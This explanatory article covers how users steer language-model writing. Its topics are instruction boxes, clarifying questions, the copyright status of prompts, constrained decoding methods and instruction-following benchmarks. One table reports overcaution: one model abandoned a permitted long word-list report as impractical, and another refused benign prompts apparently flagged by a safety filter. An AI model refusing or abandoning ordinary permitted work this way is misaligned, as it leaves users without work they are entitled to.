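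When participants had a box for instructions, they typed one with only about one in five requests for suggestions. The instructions averaged two and a half words, and 171 of the 397 were just keywords.

The instructions did help when the tool offered a single suggestion. People accepted it in 45% of attempts without the instruction box and 65% with it. When the tool offered three suggestions, the acceptance rate was 74% overall, and the box didn't improve it. In their final comments, 75 people preferred several suggestions and 23 preferred one. There were 21 people in favour of the box and 24 against it.

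Thirty-three participants said that learning to write instructions was difficult, and 25 said they hadn't used them much, some because they couldn't think of any. One found coming up with an instruction as hard as writing the text. People felt that the instruction box gave them more influence over the suggestions but was also more distracting. Dang and colleagues explain that writers have to switch from thinking about their story to thinking about what to tell the system.

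Some participants steered the model through the story instead. When people asked for help in the middle of a sentence, they wrote about one and a half more words of it beforehand if the tool offered only one suggestion than if it offered several. "The man said" leaves the model far fewer ways to go on than "The" does. One participant set up sentences so that the model would have something useful to add.

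The participants had only a few minutes with each version, and GPT-3 was much worse at following instructions than current models. A better model would make each instruction more effective, but the user would still have to think of the instruction. The tasks also favoured choosing suggestions over writing instructions, because a story about a kidnapped film star can continue in almost any way. One participant who usually knew what to say found the suggestions distracting because they were unlikely to match it.

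### Letting the model ask

For users who don't know what to mention, Subramonyam and colleagues propose a tool that detects what is missing from a prompt and requests it, for example with the question "Who is your audience?" For the birthday email, a good question would be "When and where are you meeting?" The user could answer in one line, and that answer would supply all 23 bits.

However, the model has to notice that information is missing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to fix software problems from incomplete descriptions. The agents solved more problems when follow-up exchanges supplied the missing information, but they had trouble detecting that the instructions were ambiguous.

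Programming is also a favourable case, because users can tell something is wrong when a program doesn't work. A birthday email that says "let's meet soon" is complete and sensible, so nothing in it shows that the writer has booked a table. A model could ask about every possible detail, but then the user would have to answer a questionnaire to send a short email. And a writer who hasn't decided on a tone can't answer a question about it.

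### Choosing instead of explaining

One reply is that users needn't specify everything if they can choose among several outputs. Recognising a good sentence is usually easier than describing one in advance, and Dang and colleagues give this as one reason the three suggestions were popular. If one draft in five has the right tone, and the drafts vary independently, a set of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one that does.

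Choosing between options doesn't work well for private facts. Each choice among three options conveys at most 1.6 bits, so identifying one appointment among 8.8 million possibilities would take at least 15 choices, even if every set of options split the remaining possibilities evenly ("January to April, May to August, or later?"). It would be easier to type "13 March". If the options were ordinary drafts, each with its own guess at the date, the user would need far more choices.

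Choosing among drafts also becomes slow when the texts are long. Ten birthday emails take a couple of minutes to read, but ten versions of a 20-page report could take a day. If the drafts are nearly identical, reading all ten gives the user little more choice than reading one. Choosing also helps only with faults the user can see, and a draft with the wrong opening time for the café reads as smoothly as one with the right time.

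For the birthday email, the sensible thing is to type the appointment and choose among the greetings.

### Does a prompt make its writer an author?

American copyright protects only works with a human author, so the U.S. Copyright Office has had to decide how much control a prompt gives. In January 2025, the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) announced that AI output qualifies only where a person has determined enough of its expression, and that providing prompts alone doesn't meet that standard. People can still have rights in their own writing if it remains recognisable in the output, and in creative changes they make afterwards. The Office based its view of prompts on "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so a more controllable system could lead to a different answer.

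The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* notes that AI systems can add things the user didn't ask for, leave out things they did, and return different results for the same prompt. One of its examples is a picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression. The picture also contained a human hand that didn't belong there.

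Some people who commented to the Office disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough should count as the author if the output reflects their original conception. Another commenter compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until the picture looks right. The Authors Guild compared the same user to someone spinning a roulette wheel. The Office took a similar view, describing prompt revision as "re-rolling the dice", according to Bounding Into Comics.

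Two older cases in the report suggest when a person who gives instructions counts as the author. In one, a man told a printer how to prepare a collection of maps in such detail that the printer did little more than transcribe, and the court held that the man was the author. In the other, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, which the court held were only ideas. The cases differed in how much the other party still had to decide, and with a short prompt the model decides nearly all the wording.

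This legal test measures something different from what most users want. The writer of the birthday email may have complete control over the date, time and place, but copyright doesn't protect facts. It can protect the kind of friendly sentences that surround them, but the writer may not have cared how those turned out.

A later court decision left open whether a sufficiently detailed prompt could make someone an author. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, leaving in place a ruling that denied copyright to a computer-generated image. Thaler had described the image as the work of a computer acting autonomously and claimed no part in generating it, so the courts didn't have to decide the question about prompts.

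## Can a program force given words into the text?

Seven of the phone users wanted to type in keywords for the tool to work into the text. A program can do this without changing the model by intervening in decoding, the step that picks the tokens. A keyword constraint requires a given word to appear in the text, or not to appear. Constrained decoding guarantees or favours texts that meet such constraints.

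A program can guarantee that "Café Ludmila" appears by pasting it in at a random point, but it is hard to find a text that contains the name and still reads well. Researchers developed most of the methods for this between 2017 and 2024 on models far weaker than today's, so the scores from those years are out of date. Work on the methods continued through 2026.

### Several drafts at once

Picking the most probable token at every step can produce an unlikely sentence, because a likely token may have only unlikely continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished drafts. At each step, the program extends every draft with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the few most probable results.

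Suppose the program keeps two drafts, and the text so far is "Let's meet". The model gives "at" 40% and "soon" 30%, so the program keeps both. At the next step, "Let's meet soon!" has 27%, "Let's meet at my" has 12%, and "Let's meet at Café" has only 0.4%. The program drops the draft with "Café", and no later step can bring it back.

Grid beam search, introduced in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017), groups drafts by the number of required tokens they already contain, and drafts compete only within their group. If "Café Ludmila" takes three tokens, there are four groups, for drafts with zero, one, two or three of those tokens. "Let's meet at Café" now competes only with other drafts that contain one required token, so it survives.

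A draft can add an ordinary token and stay in its group, or start a required phrase and move up one group. Once it has started a phrase, it must continue with the phrase's next token, moving up one group each time, until the phrase is complete. Only drafts in the top group can count as finished.

Grid beam search takes more computation. With three required tokens and ten drafts per group, the model has to process 40 drafts at each step instead of ten. An earlier method by Anderson and colleagues used a separate group for every combination of required words, so five words needed 32 groups, compared with six in grid beam search.

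Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, removed most of the extra computation. Their method has a fixed number of places for drafts, say ten, and divides them among the groups. If a group has too few drafts to fill its places, the spare ones go to neighbouring groups. So that drafts progress, the program always considers adding each missing word to each draft, however improbable the word is at that point. With required words, translating a sentence took about 0.6 seconds however many there were, roughly three times as long as without any.

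Both teams tested their methods on translation. Hokamp and Liu simulated a translator who supplied up to three missing words per round, and the program then retranslated the sentence with those words required. After three rounds of English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 18 to 44. Some of that gain is automatic, because the supplied words came from the human translation. But Post and Vilar found that required words tended to appear in about the same part of the sentence as in the human version (a correlation of 0.82).

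Translation is a favourable case, since the original sentence determines what the new one should say. Even there, when a required word didn't fit the meaning, the program placed it haphazardly. With only five drafts and four randomly chosen required words, the translations scored worse than those with no required words.

### All the words, but a worse sentence

An email or a story can go in many more directions than a translation. *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is the standard test for this kind of open-ended writing. It gives a model three to five common words and asks for a sentence about an everyday scene that uses all of them, in any grammatical form. For "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", a good answer is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it." Models of the time sometimes wrote that the dog threw the frisbee.

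Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, ran several methods on this test with a version of GPT-2 trained for the task. Ordinary beam search included 82% of the given words and had a BLEU score of 24.7. The methods that force the words in produced worse sentences. Grid beam search included 97% of the words, but its BLEU score fell to 16.8, and dynamic allocation did little better, at 18.6.

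One cause is that grid beam search counts the required words in a draft without regard to which ones they are. It compares a draft that contains "friend" with one that contains "Ludmila", and usually favors the first because "friend" is more common. The program keeps dropping drafts with "Ludmila" until that is the only required word left, and then has to fit it in near the end.

Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, measured this effect and corrected for it. Their version compares drafts by

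$$\ln P(\text{draft}) - C$$

where C estimates how improbable the missing words are. If "friend" makes up one in a thousand tokens and "Ludmila" one in ten million, a draft that still needs "friend" loses 6.9 points, while one that still needs "Ludmila" loses 16.1. This compensates the draft that has already dealt with the harder word.

In the first experiment, a small model wrote 1,000 one-sentence stories, each with five random required words. Under grid beam search, rarer words tended to come later (a correlation of −0.10 between a word's frequency and its place in the order). The corrected version showed no significant tendency. On CommonGen, with a larger model, the correction weakened the correlation from −0.28 to −0.06 and also found sentences to which the model assigned higher probabilities. The corrected version took about as long as the original.

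The prompts in both experiments left out the required words. This isolates the effect of decoding, but someone who wanted a good email would also tell the model about the café. When Papay and Klinger included the words in the prompt, the frequencies used for the correction shifted and the method became erratic.

### Either-or requirements and forbidden words

NeuroLogic, the method that Lu, West and colleagues proposed, accepts requirements with alternatives and bans. For the birthday email, they might be:

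> ("13 March" or "March 13") and ("7 pm" or "seven in the evening") and "Café Ludmila" and not "soon"

The program keeps track of which requirements each draft has met and which can still change. A required word stays in the draft once the model has written it, and a broken ban can't be repaired. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It discards drafts that can no longer meet every requirement, along with those that are too improbable or have met too few requirements so far.
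2. It groups the remaining drafts by which requirements they have met, so a draft with "Café Ludmila" doesn't have to compete with one that has only "7 pm".
3. It ranks the drafts in each group by probability, with a bonus for being partway through a required phrase, and takes the best from each group in turn until all places are full.

On CommonGen, NeuroLogic included 97.7% of the words and reached a BLEU score of 26.7, better than ordinary beam search. With a GPT-2 not trained for the task, it raised the share of included words from 8% to 96%. In a test on recipes, it forbade every ingredient that wasn't on the list. The share of listed ingredients that appeared rose from 86.5% to 95.8%, and extra ingredients fell from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number listed.

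These results fall just short of a guarantee because the program checks only a few drafts. If none of them meets every requirement, it returns one that meets as many as possible.

### Making related words more likely

A gentler approach changes the probabilities before the program picks a token. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, introduced Keyword2Text, which favours the keyword and words with similar meanings. For a keyword *w*, each candidate token *y* gets the score

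$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y) + \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\ \cos(\gamma(y), \gamma(w))\big)$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the model's probability. The function γ turns a word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how similar two lists are. It is 1 for the keyword itself and close to 0 for an unrelated word. The number λ sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the keyword is "café", the text so far is "Let's meet at the", and the only candidates for the next word are "restaurant", "park" and "café". With λ = 5, "restaurant" scores ln 0.20 + 5 × 0.6 = 1.39, "park" scores 0.71 and "café" scores 2.00. The program converts the scores back into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total.

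| Candidate | Model's probability | Similarity to "café" | Probability with λ = 5 | Probability with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| park | 75% | 0.2 | 15% | 0.5% |
| restaurant | 20% | 0.6 | 30% | 7% |
| café | 5% | 1 | 55% | 93% |

Favouring "restaurant" is useful even when only "café" is requested, because a text about restaurants is more likely to mention a café. Pascual and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 five unrelated keywords to fit into 90 tokens. At λ = 20, favouring only the keywords got 84% of them into the text, and favouring their neighbours too got 95%. The neighbours also made the text much more fluent. Its perplexity fell from 226 to 99, which means that another model could predict the text about as well, on average, as if each token were one of 99 equally likely options instead of 226. Favouring neighbours would probably help less with "Ludmila", whose closest neighbours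 may well be other first names.

Pushing harder toward the keywords gets more of them into the text but makes the text worse. At λ = 5, only 12% of the keywords appeared and the perplexity was 30. At λ = 10, 73% appeared and the perplexity was 45. To guarantee that all of them appear, Keyword2Text starts with a weak push and strengthens it as the text gets longer. When there is only enough room left for the missing words, it forces them in. This schedule gave a perplexity of 58, compared with 35 for text written without keywords.

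Keywords that suit the text do less harm. In a second test, GPT-2 continued news articles from their first 30 words, using keywords that people had assigned to the original articles. Readers found the results about as fluent and natural as those it wrote without keywords, and more consistent.

The user can also choose from a menu of topics instead of typing a keyword. *Changing the Mind of Transformers for Topically-Controllable Language Generation* (Chang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that reads the text so far and offers ten topics that might come next, each shown as a few related words. After "Barack Obama writes a new book", a user who picked the topic "humanity, life, spirituality" got a continuation about the role of religion in society. Users could also type a word of their own, and "zombie" produced a book called "I Don't Care...You Bet I'm a Zombie".

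The tool uses a version of GPT-2 trained to continue texts after seeing a few of the words that came next. It learned to use these hints but isn't forced to follow them. In a test with 24 openings and randomly chosen topics, raters recognised 41% of the chosen topics in the continuations, compared with 24% when the model received no topics. Fluency was nearly the same (4.07 and 4.15 out of 5). A menu of topics suits people who can't think of an instruction, like some participants in the study of GPT-3 suggestions. It won't help much with Jonas's appointment, since the menu is very unlikely to include a private booking at Café Ludmila.

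### Why a late word spoils the sentence

Suppose the birthday email needs one more sentence, which must contain "Café Ludmila". The model starts the sentence with "I" 90% of the time and with "Let's" 10% of the time. Only 1% of the sentences starting with "I" would mention the café, compared with 50% of those starting with "Let's".

A method that blocks only the tokens that would make the requirement impossible to meet doesn't block "I", because the café's name could still come later. So nine times out of ten the sentence begins "I hope you have a wonderful". When there is only enough space left for the name, the program has to finish the sentence with "Café Ludmila", even though it no longer fits well there.

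In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) required a sentence to end with "in the park". A tool that only blocked impossible tokens produced a garbled fragment about something "heavily secured", with "in the park" stuck on the end. Their own method, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

The remedy is to look ahead when choosing each token. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) has the model write a few tokens ahead from each draft, then checks how probable the required words still missing have become. In the paper's example, the text must contain "snow". "Summer" is a likelier next word than "winter", but looking ahead shows that "snow" is much more probable after "winter", so the program prefers "winter".

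They compared the methods on CommonGen with a GPT-2 trained for the task, and asked people to rate 100 of the sentences on a three-point scale.

| Method | Given words included | BLEU | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid beam search | 97.4% | 18.4 | 2.01 |
| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.5% | 18.7 | 2.15 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 | 2.50 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | 97.6% | 28.2 | 2.60 |

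All four methods include almost the same share of the given words, but their ratings differ. For "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", grid beam search produced "Soap and water scrubbed dog with a towel". NeuroLogic described a dog scrubbing its own paws. The version with lookahead described a man scrubbing a dog, the only one of the three scenes that people are likely to have seen.

Ctrl-G turns looking ahead into a general rule. It gives each candidate token *y* the weight

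$$\text{weight}(y) = p(y \mid \text{draft}) \times q(\text{requirement met} \mid \text{draft} + y)$$

and chooses among the tokens in proportion to their weights.

The first factor is the language model's probability for the token. The second is an estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the requirement if the program picks that token. In the example, "I" gets 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "Let's" gets 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. When these two products are scaled to add up to one, "Let's" has a probability of 85%. A token that makes the requirement impossible gets a probability of zero, so the finished text always meets the requirement.

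Computing the second factor exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Ctrl-G avoids this with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model for which the sum is quick to compute. The researchers train it to imitate the language model. They express the requirement as a finite automaton, a small program that reads one token at a time and tracks how much of the requirement the text has met. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton needs only three states: nothing yet, "gets" just seen, and phrase complete.

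With GPT-2, Ctrl-G included all the given words in every CommonGen sentence and reached a BLEU score of 31.5. Zhang and colleagues also used it with a 7-billion-parameter model to write story passages, and compared it with GPT-4, which received the requirements in its prompt. When a continuation had to contain one to three given phrases, Ctrl-G always included them, while GPT-4 did so in 56% of cases. Raters who didn't know about the requirements gave GPT-4's continuations 4.44 out of 5 and Ctrl-G's 3.98. When the passage had to fit between two existing pieces of text, Ctrl-G included the phrases in 100% of cases and GPT-4 in 60%, and raters scored Ctrl-G higher, at 3.56 against 3.33.

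GPT-4 is now an old model, so its failures show little about current ones. The comparison does show that guaranteeing the given words will appear can make up for a weaker model's failure to include them, but the quality of the surrounding sentences still depends on that model.

### Sampling without distorting the model

Beam search looks for a single very probable text. A user who wants several different emails needs random sampling, and then how often each text comes up matters. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that, ideally, the texts that meet the requirement should keep the same relative probabilities they had in the original model. If that model gives one email that mentions the café twice the probability of another such email, the first should still come up twice as often.

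Blocking impossible tokens violates this rule. In the example with "I" and "Let's", 85% of the model's own sentences about the café begin with "Let's", but only 10% do with blocking.

Rejection sampling follows the rule exactly. The program lets the model write freely, throws away any text without the required words, and tries again. In the example, 5.9% of sentences mention the café, so it takes 17 attempts on average. If only one text in a million qualified, it would take a million attempts on average, too many to be practical. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up the method by recording openings that can't lead to a valid text, so that later attempts avoid them.

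Sequential Monte Carlo is a compromise that Loula and colleagues applied to language models in 2025. Dang, Song and colleagues describe its steps in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026). The program writes several drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. Whenever it blocks some tokens for a draft, it multiplies that draft's weight by the share of probability left on the allowed tokens. It then draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so drafts with high weights get copied and those with low weights disappear.

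If the program writes ten drafts of the sentence for Jonas, any draft that mentions the café unprompted keeps its full weight. If the program has to force "Café" after "wonderful", where the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100,000, it divides that draft's weight by 100,000. It will then almost certainly replace the draft with a copy of a better one, if there is one. But in about 54% of runs, none of the ten drafts would mention the café unprompted, so the program could only choose among bad ones.

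More drafts would help, but they take more computation. Dang, Song and colleagues improve the drafts instead. Their first method blocks any token that would leave too little room to meet the requirement, which guarantees that the text meets it within the length limit. Ordinary blocking doesn't guarantee this, because a model could keep writing acceptable text until it reached the limit without meeting the requirement. Their second method adds a hidden Markov model, much as Ctrl-G does, to favour tokens that make the text likely to meet the requirement. In tests on CommonGen, database queries and calls to other programs, the new methods needed far fewer drafts than ordinary blocking to approach the ideal probabilities.

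Researchers are also using sampling to meet requirements other than single words. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to small models to control the grammar of texts for language learners.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A required word can come too late only if the model writes in order. Some methods avoid this problem by starting with the keywords and building the sentence around them. POINTER, for example, first inserts the important words between the keywords, then adds details, and ends with small words such as pronouns and prepositions. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses a modified version of POINTER for short texts. This version is designed to keep most of the keywords, and it can delete words that turn out to be improbable and predict them again.

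Diffusion language models also work on the whole text at once. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, using probabilities for every position. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) tested such models on longer answers that had to include four keywords. The fluency of the output differed considerably between decoding methods, but they all included 3.6 to 3.7 of the keywords on average, so working on the whole text at once evidently did not ensure that all four appeared.

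Blocking tokens doesn't work for these models, because they choose several tokens at once without coordinating them. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character text that must be a number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, but if the model takes the first character from ".1" and the second from "1.", it produces "..". In the same way, two good placements of "Café Ludmila" could combine into "Café Café".

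Their method uses a finite automaton and draws the tokens for all positions together, so only valid combinations can come up. On a test of calls to other programs, it raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5%. When the model chose tokens at random instead of taking the most probable ones, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. The method added less than 5% to the running time. The tests involved formats and puzzles, so they don't show how natural an email with required phrases would sound.

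Other diffusion models represent unfinished text as a grid of numbers and turn it into words only at the end. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) presents a method for pushing those numbers toward text that fits a required pattern, without retraining the model. With a limited number of tokens, this method met the requirements more reliably than constrained decoding in left-to-right models and produced better text.

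### What the guarantee covers

Even a program that guarantees a word will appear does not guarantee that it will have the meaning the user intended. One sample text from Keyword2Text had to include "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle". The text is about rowing, but "row" appears only inside "rowers", "eight" only in "Eight months ago", and "settle" only in "settle the question". A user who wanted a story about a rowing eight would not get one, even though the text contains all five words.

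In the email to Jonas, "I can't make it to Café Ludmila at 7 pm on Friday 13 March" would contain every required phrase but cancel the appointment. Bans have the same weakness, since a model forbidden to use "soon" can write "before long".

A longer required phrase, such as "we're meeting at Café Ludmila at 7 pm on Friday 13 March", leaves less room for this. Post and Vilar also found that their method placed whole phrases more easily than separate words. But then the user has written the important sentence, as GPT-2's users had to, and the model could still put "I don't know who told you that" in front of it. Decoding methods that favour supplied facts are meant to solve this problem, but they need a way to judge what a sentence means.

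### Who can use these methods

Nearly all of these methods need the model's probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next. This applies to grid beam search, dynamic allocation, NeuroLogic, Keyword2Text, Ctrl-G and sequential Monte Carlo. For its story passages, Ctrl-G also needed a hidden Markov model trained on 5 million texts from the language model, and the topic menus needed a retrained language model. Users can meet these conditions if they run an open model on their own computer, but a hosted chat service returns finished text and gives them no control over decoding.

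The company that runs the model can apply constrained decoding on its own servers. Dang, Song and colleagues report that OpenAI does so in its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. Such systems are mainly meant to make the output fit a data format that other software can read. As far as the researchers know, these systems block tokens one at a time and don't guarantee a complete result within the length limit.

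Plain rejection sampling needs only finished texts, so anyone can do it by hand. A chat user can ask for an email, search it for "Café Ludmila", and ask again if the name is missing. If each attempt has a 90% chance of including every required word, and the attempts are independent, two attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one email with them all.

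## Is it enough to ask for the words in the prompt?

A chat user can't control decoding but can type "mention Café Ludmila". Current models nearly always include one or two names when asked. Requests fail more often when there are many of them, when they forbid something, or when the user made them many messages ago.

### Requests that a program can check

In most research on this question, a simple program can check whether the model followed the request. IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, has about 500 prompts with 25 kinds of request, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the test, argues that human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a model used as a judge may be biased or not good enough.

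*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 of these kinds of request to build a harder test, ManyIFEval. The test attaches between one and ten compatible requests to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. When GPT-4o had only one request to meet, it included the given keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time.

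With ten requests at once, GPT-4o met all of them in only 21% of its answers.

### Why many requests fail together

The chances multiply, as with the four details of the birthday email. A model that meets each of *n* independent requests with probability *p* meets them all with probability $p^n$. If it meets each request 98% of the time, it meets all of them in 82% of answers when there are ten requests, but in only 36% when there are fifty. To meet all fifty in 90% of answers, it would have to meet each one 99.8% of the time.

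This explains only part of GPT-4o's result. The model met a single request 94% of the time on average. At that rate, it would meet all ten requests 54% of the time, but it actually did so 21% of the time. With ten requests in the prompt, its success rate on each one fell to 85%, and 0.85 to the tenth power is 20%, close to the actual result.

Harada and colleagues found the same pattern across six models. When they estimated how often a model would meet all ten requests by multiplying the success rates for each request made alone, they were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they used the rates measured with all ten requests present, the error was 2 points. So the requests seem to fail more or less independently, but each becomes more likely to fail as the user adds others.

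Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. With ten requests in the prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting met 98% of the individual requests, and met all ten in 78% of its answers. The intermediate text from another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, covered the requests one by one and included a plan for meeting each.

Requests can also interfere with each other. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, had models write marketing emails, reviews and memos with up to 20 requests each. Nearly all the models were less likely to reach a requested level of readability when they also used the given keywords. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with the keyword request in 94% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99%, but these figures overstate compliance because the researchers counted any score of at least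 half as full compliance.

### Five hundred words in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists. In its test, IFScale, a model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500. The words come from American companies' annual filings, and the researchers kept the 500 that a small model was least likely to write. The prompt lists each word as a separate instruction, and a program searches the report for it. If a model returned a bare list of words, a refusal or an incoherent report, the researchers asked it again.

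The researchers tested 20 models from seven companies, using five random word lists of each length. When a list had 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of them. OpenAI's o3 included 63% and Claude Sonnet 4 included 43%.

As the list of words grew, the models' scores declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then dropped sharply and became less consistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped early and levelled off at 7 to 15%.

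When a model failed to use a requested word, it usually left the word out entirely. Sometimes it used a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but with 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for each one it changed. Omissions are hard to spot by reading because a report without the word "logistics" looks normal.

The order of the list mattered most when it contained around 150 to 200 words. At that length, nearly all models missed more words from the last third than from the first. Above 300 words, the errors were spread more evenly. Putting the most important words first may therefore help with a fairly long list but does little for a very long one. For shorter lists of mixed requests, the effect of order varied by model. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models favoured requests near the beginning, while Claude and Gemini favoured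 later ones.

Long lists also slowed OpenAI's o4-mini, which took 12 seconds with 10 words and more than seven minutes with 250. With a 500-word list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent. Most other models' reports stayed about as coherent as before.

### The same test a year later

These scores went out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, repeated the experiment in May 2026. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) reports that three of the original models scored about the same as before, differing by under 3 points on short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 words to find their limits.

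| Model | Result on longer lists | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000 | Sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000 words | Used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half the words at 5,000 | Left words out, and refused prompts in which some combination of words apparently set off a safety filter |
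| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to slip at about 750 words and missed nearly half at 2,000 | Left words out |

Arize has a commercial interest in the subject and tested GPT-5.5 with only 92 calls, so the exact limits are uncertain. But the improvement is far too large to be due to chance, and it covers any list of words that a person is likely to type. The birthday email has four details, and even 2025 models rarely had trouble with ten words.

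### Why perfect answers still disappear

Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026) seems to contradict this. Eliav asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same. They set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule, and an answer counted as perfect only if it broke none.

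| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 0.6% |

The results seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Arize reports the share of words included, while Eliav's table gives the share of answers with everything right. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words is missing 50, so it would not count as perfect in Eliav's table. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 1.7% of its answers will be perfect.

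The kinds of rule also differ, because a model can add a missing word almost anywhere in a report of any length, while every word added to Eliav's essays counted toward the limit. Eliav also found almost no perfect answers by 80 rules, even when only the five fixed rules counted. Since those five alone spoiled nearly every answer, we can't tell from the zeros in the table how well the models handled the words.

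Finally, Arize tested some of the strongest models available that spring. Eliav tested mostly smaller or cheaper ones, and ran the two Qwen models with reasoning off.

The right measure depends on the text. Someone who wants 50 search terms on a web page can accept 49, but an invitation needs the time as well as the day and place.

Eliav also tested common advice about writing prompts. Headings and bullet points gave no reliable advantage over plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse when the rules came as a paragraph or a table, and in many of these cases it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

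Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that none of these tests measures how many instructions a model can handle. Each new word has to fit into the same text as all the others, so the writing gets harder, as it would for a person. Kutomanov instead gives the model a meaningless string of nouns and a list of replacements, such as "stone" for every "lake", and asks it to copy the string with the replacements made. The model doesn't have to compose a text, so no replacement makes another harder to fit in.

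In 642,430 such replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. When it had to replace every word in the string, the limit was only 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models. But they suggest that a longer list can overload a model even when each item is easy to satisfy.

### The same request in different words

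Success can also depend on how the user phrases the request. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer short questions and use a given word exactly once. Six models did so 77.4% of the time when the request was phrased positively. The rate fell to 55.3% when the researchers phrased it as a prohibition ("do not") and to 44.3% when they phrased it as something to avoid.

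The effect varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Small did much worse with the negative versions. Almost all the extra failures were answers that left out the keyword. Across these six models and a seventh, the share of such answers was 22.8% with the positive wording and 58.9% with "avoid". Some models seem to have left out the keyword because "avoid" appeared near it.

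Negative wording is only part of the explanation, though. In another experiment, nine models had to answer in an exact number of words, and their success differed even between two positive instructions. They succeeded 54.9% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but only 36.7% when told "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". When told "Avoid using any number of words other than N", they succeeded 33.8% of the time, only slightly less often than with the longer positive instruction. When the task was to produce a strict data format, "avoid" worked best, although success rates were low for every wording.

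People had little difficulty interpreting the word-count request. Five annotators judged six wordings of it, and for each wording at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words.

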